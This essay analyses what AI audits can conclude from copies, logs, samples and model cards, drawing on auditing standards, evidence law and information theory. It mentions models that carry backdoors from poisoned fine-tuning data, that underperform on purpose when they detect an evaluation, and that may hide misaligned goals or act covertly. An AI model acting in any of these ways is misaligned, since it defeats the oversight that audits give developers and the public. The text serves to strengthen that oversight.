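# What AI audits can conclude from copies, logs and summaries instead of original weights and raw records

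## Original records, derived artefacts and what an audit claims

An AI audit examines an AI system, and usually the company that runs it, and ends in a statement that some claim about the system is true or that the company meets some standard. Auditors seldom see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the complete records of how the developer trained it and how people have used it, though these seem to be the best evidence for such a statement. They work mostly from saved answers, exported logs, company summaries and model cards, which are documents in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits (longer versions are called system cards).

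SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This commitment is part of a voluntary White House accord of September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

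Suppose an auditor receives a system card, a file of 300 saved answers and an export of one month's logs from a developer. The developer's board wants to know whether the deployed model is safe and whether the company trained it as the system card describes. The auditor cannot answer either question as posed, because each combines several claims that need different evidence. The three items are relevant to some of those claims but barely relevant to others.

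### Terms

Weights, together with the code that runs them, determine how a model responds. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights saved during training, and a single training run can produce many. Users interact with the deployed system, which combines the weights with the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's input), filters, tools, settings and serving software. A transcript records one model run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Training records include the training data, the run's code, settings and logs, and accounts of how much computing power it used.

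An original record is the first stored form of the thing a claim is about. A derived artefact is anything made from an original record by copying, converting or summarising it, or by selecting from it. Everything in the auditor's folder is derived, at least for the board's two questions. Someone selected the 300 answers from a larger number of runs, a program converted database entries into the log export, and staff summarised test results in the system card.

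Auditors describe their access to a model with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, they can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some internals and records, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect and modify the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Under these definitions, an auditor can have full white-box access without having any training records. A model card also counts as outside-the-box access, though a limited form of it.

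Later papers differ on whether access to a model includes information about its training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately, much as Casper and colleagues do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. So does *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident and uses "grey-box" for the position of a firm that runs someone else's model.

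| Work | What grey-box access includes | Where training data belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Some internal values, or output probabilities | Outside-the-box access |
| Charnock and colleagues | Output probabilities, some internal values, further training on the auditor's own data | A separate scale of "model information" |
| Brundage and colleagues | Chain of thought, raw output scores, samples of internal logs | White-box access |
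| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Serving logs, system prompts, tool-call records, stores of documents that the model consults | White-box access |

A reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" therefore cannot know whether the auditors saw any training data.

An auditor who has only the folder of 300 saved answers has less than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box querying as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because an auditor can repeat it with few resources and partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Both advantages depend on live querying. Somebody else chose the questions behind the saved answers, and the auditor cannot ask new ones. Even live results are faithful only to the system that the auditor queried, which may not be the one that the public uses.

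### Which record is original

For claims about what a fixed model computes from a given input, the weights and the code that runs them are the original. An exact digital copy serves as well, provided the auditor can establish that it is exact. Other kinds of claims can have different originals.

For a claim about training, the same weights are a derived artefact, because the training run produced them. The original records are the run's data, code, settings and logs, and much of the training history cannot be recovered from the weights. For a claim about the deployed system, the weights are original but incomplete, because a developer can change what users see by editing the system prompt or switching off a filter, without altering the weights.

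Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident that brings this out. A financial advice firm runs an assistant on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Three parties investigate:

- The model's provider holds the weights and the training data, and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set).
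- The firm holds prompts, logs, tool-call records and the store of documents that the assistant consulted. It can show that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured.
- The regulator has transcripts and a version label, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It can demonstrate the harmful pattern on a stand-in model, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read.

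Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the three conclusions as high, medium and low confidence, in that order. The ranking suits their question, which is what caused the steering, but it would not suit every question about the incident. If a client wants to know whether the assistant sent the order on a given afternoon, the firm's tool-call record is the original and the provider's weights are no help.

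Sometimes no original record survives. A model's full input at a given moment, including its system prompt and any documents it had looked up, is usually lost when the request ends unless the serving software stored it. Weights and training data last far longer, but they stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence that could best explain an incident is therefore often the hardest for the first party harmed to obtain.

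### Four kinds of claim

The claims that a model is "safe" or was "trained as described" each consist of smaller claims. Nearly all of these are of four kinds: that an event occurred, that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate, that a behaviour never occurs, or that the company followed a process.

An audit might claim that a model gave a user instructions for making a toxin on 3 March. A single authentic transcript from that model can establish this, even if a hostile critic picked it out of a million harmless ones, because how the transcript was chosen doesn't affect whether the exchange happened.

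The 300 saved answers can support a claim about a rate, for instance that the model refuses 98 per cent of such requests, only if the auditor knows how the answers were chosen, from what larger set, and whether that set resembles real use. A similar rule applies in financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, allows auditors to pick out items that look suspicious or unusually large, but forbids them to project the results of testing those items onto the rest.

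A claim that the model never gives such instructions is harder still to support, because a single counterexample would refute it and even a long file of good answers cannot rule one out. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system completely from its inputs and outputs, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. They report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only on a secret trigger). *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

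The last kind of claim concerns what people and machines did, for example that the company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and finished its safety tests before launch. A model's answers can cast doubt on such a claim but can hardly establish it, since a model might lack some piece of knowledge for reasons unrelated to any filter. The original records here include filtering logs, approval emails, request tickets and decision logs. Brundage and colleagues list the last three among the material a company might open to auditors. A system card is an original record only of what the company told the public. Frontier Model Forum concedes that documentation represents "intended designs rather than operational implementations".

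Derived artefacts are at their best with events. The assurances that boards and governments most want are mostly of the other three kinds.

### Four questions for every artefact

Before deciding what an artefact implies, an auditor has to ask whether it is authentic, whether it is complete, whether it was converted accurately, and whether it concerns the system the claim is about. Each question has a counterpart in *AS 1105*, though financial auditors apply these to invoices and ledgers.

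Authenticity means that the artefact is what its supplier says it is and that nobody has altered it. Under the accounting standard, auditors need not be experts in document authentication, but they must modify their procedures or carry out extra ones if they see signs of an undisclosed change. For the log export, the auditor would want a way to check the file against the log as the system wrote it.

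Completeness means that the artefact leaves out nothing relevant to the claim. Missing entries may leave no trace in an export, so reading it more carefully often won't reveal a gap. The auditor needs to compare the export with a total from another source, such as the number of requests the company billed to customers. The PCAOB tells auditors who rely on company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. Brundage and colleagues regard the "completeness problem" as the core difficulty in the most demanding audits, where the auditor must confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run, including any it would prefer to withhold.

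Conversion is easy to overlook in digital records. *AS 1105* treats original documents as more reliable than photocopies and digitised versions, and bases the reliability of a converted document on the controls over its conversion. An export program may cut long answers short or drop the field that records which tools the model called. Summarising is also a form of conversion. Before a system card can give a refusal rate of 98 per cent, somebody has to decide whether a weak warning followed by a useful answer counts as a refusal.

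It may also be unclear which system the artefact concerns. The 300 answers may come from an earlier checkpoint, or from the model without its filters. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change so much during a 20-working-day evaluation that the tested version no longer resembles the released one closely enough. In the invented incident, the regulator faced the same problem afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No such mechanism is yet in general use.

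An artefact can pass three of these tests and still be worthless because it fails the fourth. For example, a transcript can be complete, unaltered and perfectly exported but come from the wrong model, so it is not evidence about the model being audited. Having 3,000 answers of unknown origin is little better than having 300. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

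### Why auditors receive copies

Developers have good reasons to hand over derived artefacts instead of originals. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who steals them has the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and add that evaluators who serve several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Training data may show competitors how a company gathers and filters its material. Logs contain what users typed, often in confidence. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access, acknowledge that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

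Access also costs money and staff time. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an audit, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000 for the least demanding kind and several million dollars a year for the most demanding. And the originals can be too large for anyone to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the non-profit evaluator METR, examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The three researchers received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR estimates that the work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. An auditor in that position summarises the originals and then relies on the summaries, so the problem of derived artefacts returns later even with full access.

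The Frontier Model Forum concludes from such considerations that assessors should generally get "only the minimum information necessary", while developers protect assets such as training data and weights. Its report describes assessors who re-run a developer's tests, review its methods or use their own, and it says that re-running tests often exposes errors in the original work. But it adds that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the first test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to provide.

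Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, write that most outside assessments today rest on public information and publicly available products, which are "valuable but insufficient". Public documents rarely show the precise conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Both sides have a stake in the matter. The Forum represents the companies that would bear the burden of providing access, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research.

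The two positions are closer than they look, since Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and the Forum admits the limits of documents. They disagree about how much disclosure is "necessary", which depends on the claim being audited. One transcript with proof of its origin may be enough to show that an event occurred, but showing that a company followed its stated process throughout a training run requires at least some of the records that the Forum's principle is meant to protect.

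Developers can give auditors much more than copies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR could query the models itself, but it relied on information the companies supplied about how they used and monitored AI internally.

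## How copying, selection and summary weaken evidence

Before a record reaches an auditor, somebody may copy it, select parts of it or summarize it. A copy can lose details such as timestamps, and whoever handles it may be able to alter it. A selection can misrepresent the whole record even if every item in it is accurate. A summary replaces the items with somebody's conclusions about them. Information theory limits what an auditor can recover after any of these steps, and in simple cases basic arithmetic gives the size of the loss.

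### The data-processing inequality

Let X be the fact that the auditor wants to know, such as whether a system has a certain fault. Let Y be the original record, whose contents depend on X, and let Z be an extract or summary that somebody makes from Y alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Processing a record cannot produce a document with more information about the fault than the record contained.

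*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. It writes the information that Y and Z together hold about X in two ways, which must be equal:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who has read the whole record learns nothing more about the fault from a summary of it, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Someone who has read only the summary may or may not learn more from the record, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero or positive. The inequality follows, and I(X;Y|Z) is exactly how much information about the fault is lost in the summary.

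How much evidence a summary loses depends on the claim being tested, and the loss can be zero. Suppose an auditor accepts the rule testers used to mark 300 independent, randomly drawn outputs as passes or failures. The number of failures and the total then provide as much evidence about the failure rate as the 300 separate marks, so statisticians call them a sufficient statistic. The same two numbers are almost useless to an auditor who wants to know which kinds of request cause failures.

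Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that a summary in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 leaves out important evidence. The card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. That is the number that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could represent anywhere from four to twenty harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of the total. Anyone with the original scores could count the harmful responses, but nobody can work out the exact number from the card alone.

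The inequality holds only if the summary comes from the record alone. An engineer who writes up an incident may include remembered details that are not in the logs. For those details, the auditor relies on the engineer's memory and candour.

It also assumes a reader with unlimited time and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information a limited reader can extract, and by that measure processing can increase information. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to datasets and notes that a derived feature adds no new information but can make existing information more usable.

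METR's researchers, who had more transcripts than they could read, were limited readers in this sense, and they might have learned more in an afternoon from a good summary than from the raw text. But nobody can tell from a summary alone what its author left out. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, lists tractable computation and less noise among the benefits of processing data, but warns that no amount of processing "is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data". An auditor does best using a summary as a guide and keeping access to the originals.

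### What a clean file is worth

Suppose that 20 per cent of systems of a certain kind have a serious fault, and that sound systems always produce clean records. When a system has the fault, its complete raw records reveal it 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 have the fault. The raw records reveal it in 180 of these, so the other 20 have clean records, as do the 800 sound systems. If an auditor sees clean raw records, the chance that the system is faulty is therefore 20 in 820, or 2.4 per cent, down from 20 per cent.

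Now suppose the company chooses the extract from the records, and the extract looks clean for 70 per cent of faulty systems. The extracts then reveal only 60 of the 200 faulty systems. The other 140 have clean extracts, as do the 800 sound systems, so a system with a clean extract has a 14.9 per cent chance of being faulty.

| What the auditor sees | Chance it looks clean despite a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Average information about the fault |
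|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20% | 0 bits |
| Complete raw records | 10% | 2.4% | 0.59 bits |
| Company-chosen extract | 70% | 14.9% | 0.15 bits |
| Extract that always looks clean | 100% | 20% | 0 bits |

The right-hand column shows the mutual information from the inequality, out of a starting uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Even if every line of the extract is true, the extract is weak evidence because it would probably have looked much the same if something had been wrong.

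Asking for more extracts gives an auditor limited extra evidence when one company chooses them all by the same method, because whatever kept the fault out of the first will tend to keep it out of the others. Even if each extract independently had a 70 per cent chance of hiding the fault, the auditor would need seven clean extracts to match a single clean look at the raw records.

The auditor needs a source for figures like 90 and 70 per cent. Kaur discusses this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the arithmetic is the same. How much a clean result lowers the odds of danger depends on how often the procedure raises an alarm when the model is dangerous and how often it does so when the model is acceptable. In one of Kaur's illustrations these rates are 90 and 10 per cent, and a single clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. If the rates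 are 90 and 85 per cent, even five clean results in a row divide the odds by less than eight.

Kaur recommends measuring how often a test flags dangerous models by using a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their tests detect them. An auditor could check a company's extracts in a similar way, by having staff apply the same selection method to records with a known fault and counting how often the fault still appears in the extracts.

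The acceptable chance of a fault depends on how much worse it would be to release a faulty system than to delay a sound one. If it would be ten times as bad, Kaur's decision rule permits release only when the odds of a fault are 1 to 10 or lower. Clean raw records bring the odds to 1 to 40, which is low enough, but the clean extract leaves them at about 1 to 6, which is too high. If a faulty release would be a hundred times as bad, even the clean raw records would not be enough to permit release.

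### Random samples and chosen samples

An auditor who draws 300 outputs at random and finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent outputs all pass is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the failure rate were any higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit after n trials without a failure is approximately 3/n.

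Medical researchers have long used the rule. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applied it to published series of keyhole operations. No series reported a patient who died or lost a limb because of a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100. These are worst cases, not estimates, but Eypasch thought them high enough to make surgeons' claims for the new technique premature if they rested on single studies.

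A test with 300 clean outputs is very weak evidence that a model does not cause rare harms. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass such a test 97 per cent of the time, then produce about 100 failures in its first million public answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that tests can miss failures for this reason even when the test questions closely resemble real ones. The paper instead forecasts failures from a continuous measure of risk for each query, which grows predictably from test scale to deployment scale. A file that records only "pass" or "fail" for each answer lacks the data needed for such a forecast.

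The rule of three also needs a random sample. Suppose a company has 3,000 outputs and chooses 300 to hand over, all of which pass. The auditor knows nothing about the other 2,700, so up to 90 per cent of the pool could have failed. If the auditor had drawn the 300 at random, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most 28 of the 3,000 had failed. The 300 files could be identical in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how they were chosen.

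A company that chooses which outputs to hand over can make up for this by handing over more. To bring the worst case down to 1 per cent, it would have to supply 2,970 of the 3,000. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports: if 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglary, that is much better evidence that burglary is rare than if 10 per cent do.

Selection can also help the auditor. Suppose an automated screen ranks the pool by how suspicious each output looks, and the top 300 turn out to be harmless. If the screen works, this is more reassuring than finding 300 random outputs harmless. The rule of three still does not apply, so the auditor has to argue from the quality of the screen.

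Companies can select outputs without intending to mislead anyone. For example, a team may run a prompt ten times while adjusting a test and save only the last answer, which can hide failures in the other nine. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers for each configuration and found that every model sometimes failed on prompts it had otherwise handled safely. The failure rate was about 5.5 per cent even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A model that fails a prompt at this rate will pass it 94.5 per cent of the time in a single run, and ten times in a row 57 per cent of the time.

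Even a properly drawn random sample can provide less evidence than its size suggests. If the 300 outputs come from 30 questions, each worded ten ways, a model that handles one wording of a question well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur applies a standard statistical correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 outputs count as about 158, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 2. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a fuller model of the dependence for formal reporting.

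A random sample is also evidence only about the pool it came from. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on the test prompts therefore sets no limit on failures in ordinary use unless someone can justify generalizing from one to the other. The prompts may still imitate attackers well, since attackers' messages also look unlike ordinary use.

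### One bad output against many clean ones

One authentic bad output is enough to prove that a behaviour has occurred, but clean copies cannot prove that it never occurs, however many there are. In the example of the 1,000 systems, an extract that shows the fault raises the probability of a fault from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, while a clean extract lowers it only to 15 per cent.

That jump to 100 per cent holds only if sound systems never produce a bad-looking extract. But somebody might forge a transcript, or attach the wrong model's name to a real one. If one sound system in a hundred had a forged or mislabelled entry in its extract, 60 faulty systems and 8 sound ones would look bad, and a system that looked bad would have an 88 per cent chance of being faulty. Auditors short of time should therefore concentrate on checking that damaging evidence is authentic and that reassuring evidence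 is complete.

The asymmetry also weakens when auditors want to know how often a model fails rather than whether it ever does. Kaur considers using AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A run with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with one failure also favours it, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1 per cent rate should fail about five times. Both results point in the same direction, although Kaur presents this as a case where no failures is stronger evidence than one.

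If the rates are ten times lower, at 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, one failure favours the higher rate by roughly 1.5 to 1, and a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Both results are weak evidence about the rate. One failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of the harmful output, but when the behaviour is rare, a clean run is almost no evidence that it isn't.

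### Copies in financial auditing

Financial auditors dealt with these problems long before anyone audited a language model. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks originals above copies and requires auditors to test information that a company produces. It also ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above the company's own files. Asking staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

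Information from an outside source can reach the auditor through the company being audited. An AI developer might pass on a cloud provider's bill for computing time, or the results of an outside testing firm. Paragraph .10A of *AS 1105* covers the financial equivalents, such as shipping documents and purchase orders that a company received electronically. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that should have prevented modification. The paragraph applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

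The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, objected to wording in the PCAOB's draft that seemed to require certain tests of controls in all circumstances (CAQ, 2023). It also asked the PCAOB to update the language about "original documents" in the draft's passage on electronic evidence. The PCAOB kept the ranking of originals above copies but later softened the testing requirement. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip separate testing if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility that somebody modified the information enough to make it unreliable. Someone auditing an AI developer would find that hard to conclude about a file the developer has stored and processed itself, because the developer has an interest in the result.

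Many other countries base their rules on International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500. The New Zealand edition, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), ranks originals and copies in the same way but warns that such generalisations have important exceptions. For instance, an original may not exist because the company throws paper away after scanning it. Electronic information can also become irretrievable after a time, so auditors may have to ask a company to keep it, or do their work while it is available. The same advice applies to an AI auditor who needs a model's full inputs.

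XRB's standard also gives an accounting example of why auditors look for omissions outside the company's own list. An auditor checking whether a company has understated its debts learns nothing from the list of recorded debts, but later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements can reveal missing ones. The standard also treats management's refusal to provide a statement the auditor asked for as evidence in itself.

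The international board that writes the ISAs is now revising this one. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not just consider them as they must now. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and absence of bias. An extract chosen by the company most obviously falls short on absence of bias. Comments on the draft close on 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026).

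### Copies and summaries in court

American federal courts deal with copies under Rules 1001 to 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party must normally produce the original to prove what a document contains, but for electronically stored information, Rule 1001 counts any printout or other readable output as an original if it accurately reflects the information. A duplicate is an accurate copy made by a process such as photocopying or electronic copying. Rule 1003 admits duplicates on the same terms as the original, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or relying on the duplicate would be unfair.

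Rule 1004 allows other evidence of an original's contents if the original is lost, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. It also allows such evidence if the opponent controls the original, knew that its contents would be at issue and fails to bring it. A user with only a screenshot of a harmful answer could use this provision in a dispute with a developer that holds the log. Rule 1005 allows copies of public records if an official certifies them or a witness has compared them with the original.

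Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the contents of records too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently, but the party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other side for inspection or copying. The judge may also order the party to bring them to court. An auditor needs similar access when a developer summarizes a million log entries. Nobody will read them all, but the summary is much more credible if the auditor can open any entry and check the summary against it.

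These rules determine whether a court may consider a copy, but the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves. The rules do little about selection, since a perfect duplicate of one carefully chosen page satisfies them. Rule 106 partly addresses this by letting one side, when the other introduces part of a statement, insist on any other part that the court should in fairness consider with it. To use this right, though, a party has to know that the other part exists.

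### True copies in medicines regulation

Medicines regulators are stricter about printouts because their inspectors may need to reconstruct how a laboratory arrived at a result. The 2018 data integrity guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency defines a "true copy" as one that has been verified, by a dated signature or through a validated process, to have the same information as the original. That information includes metadata, the data that describe the record's context and structure. For example, a reader can't interpret a measurement of 23 without knowing the unit, the sample and the time it was taken.

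In guidance from the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes static records, such as a sheet of paper or an image, from dynamic ones, which a user can work with. Chromatography, a technique for separating and measuring the chemicals in a sample, produces dynamic records. An analyst can move the baseline of the trace and reprocess the data, which makes a peak look larger or smaller. A printout shows only one version of the trace, so an inspector who has only the paper cannot reprocess the data and may not be able to see how often the analyst did so before printing. The agency therefore does not regard the printout as a complete copy. It does accept printouts from simple instruments, such as some balances, when the printout is itself the original record.

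An accurate printout is enough for a court deciding which words appeared on a screen, but an inspector checking whether somebody reached a result properly also needs the settings and the history of changes. A saved answer from a language model is much like the chromatography printout. It preserves the words but usually leaves out the system prompt, the temperature and the number of earlier attempts, and without these an auditor cannot rerun the request under the same conditions.

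### Where a model differs from a ledger

Accounting rules define what counts as a sale, so a ledger entry for a £5,000 sale has an agreed meaning, and the auditor can ask the customer to confirm the transaction. Once the auditor knows that the entries are authentic and the ledger is complete, they can add up the entries to find total sales. *AS 1105* allows auditors to test every item in an account. Some AI records are much like ledger entries, such as a log entry for a payment that an AI agent made or the signed approval for a model's release.

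A model's tendencies are different, because an auditor has to infer them. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to provoke the harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they draw the sample. Changing any of these alters the rate even when the model stays the same. An auditor also cannot test every request, because there is no complete list of what people might ask.

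The model may also behave differently during a test. *AS 1105* warns of a similar problem with staff, who may work differently while an auditor watches them. That problem is milder because reading ledger entries does not change them. Kaur cites work showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model does this, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

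In accounting, the closest counterpart to a model's failure rate is an estimate, such as a bank's forecast of how many borrowers will default. When a company's specialist prepares such an estimate, PCAOB rules require the auditor to test the company's data behind it and evaluate the assumptions and method. For a failure rate, the auditor would test the prompts and answers, and evaluate the scoring rule and the argument that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use.

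Even accountants find estimates difficult to audit. Respondents to a 2026 IAASB survey thought the board's revised standard on estimates had strengthened audits, but they still had trouble choosing an approach and developing their own estimate or range. A bank's auditor can at least compare last year's forecast with the loans that later went bad, but AI developers replace their models so often that an auditor may never be able to make a similar comparison.

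## Model cards and summary reports

Most people outside an AI company learn a model's failure rates from a document the developer wrote. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card with each trained model. The card would be a page or two long and would list the model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people, since an overall average can hide poor results for one group. One of their examples was a program that detected smiles in photographs.

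The documents for leading models are now far longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers' public documentation. Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, and six compared a new version's results with earlier versions'.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses test results and other evidence to argue that the risk of a particular kind of catastrophe is low. The August 2026 edition covers events up to 15 July and deals with autonomous behaviour, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

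### How a test result reaches a card

Suppose a developer tests its model on 200 questions about laboratory work, running it five times on each. Human experts average 60 per cent on the same questions. Of the model's 1,000 runs, 480 give a right answer, 480 give a wrong one and 40 crash. If staff ignore the crashed runs, the model scores 50 per cent. If they count crashes as failures, it scores 48 per cent. If they count a question as solved when any of its five runs gives a right answer, and 140 questions meet that standard, it scores 70 per cent. All three scores are accurate, but two are below the experts' average and one is above it.

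A reported figure may leave out some runs. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded the model for seeking power. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, and that a basic human check had found these no more worrying than the rest.

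A person or another model then scores the answers. A fault in the questions or the marking shifts every score in the same direction, so repeating the test will not correct it. An early version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, made models look more capable than they were. METR reports that OpenAI's final results came from a corrected version.

The developer also chooses the test settings, including the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, the form of the answers and whether the safeguards are on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that reporting only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users found a jailbreak.

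Aggregation turns many scores into a few. The Claude 2 model card lost information at this step because it gave the number of harmful prompts but not the number of harmful responses.

Whoever writes a model card decides which results to include and how to describe them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic included a score from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. The system card called the score "an approximate upper bound" on how well the model could do, but METR expected that further training could raise it. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Errors in a card can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly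 more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Redaction is the last step at which information is lost, and the only one where readers can see the loss, provided the company marks it. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report and marked each with a footnote, but it did not footnote the 4 per cent of environments that went unscanned.

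### What a card's statements support

A card mixes statements that need very different amounts of checking.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a reader can conclude without further checking |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model accepts images as well as text | The developer describes the model this way; users can often confirm it by trying the product |
| Measured result | The model answered 59 per cent of a set of questions correctly | The developer reports this score, under conditions that the card may describe only in part |
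| Process claim | Staff removed the test questions from the training data | The developer says that staff did this |
| Claim of absence | Tests found no evidence of dangerous goals | The developer reports that its own methods found nothing |

Readers easily take a statement that an assessment found no evidence of a problem to mean more than it does. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning stable aims that conflict with what its developers intended. It separately claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR agreed with the first claim but was "uncertain" about the second, partly because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. A reader needs both claims to conclude that the goals are probably absent.

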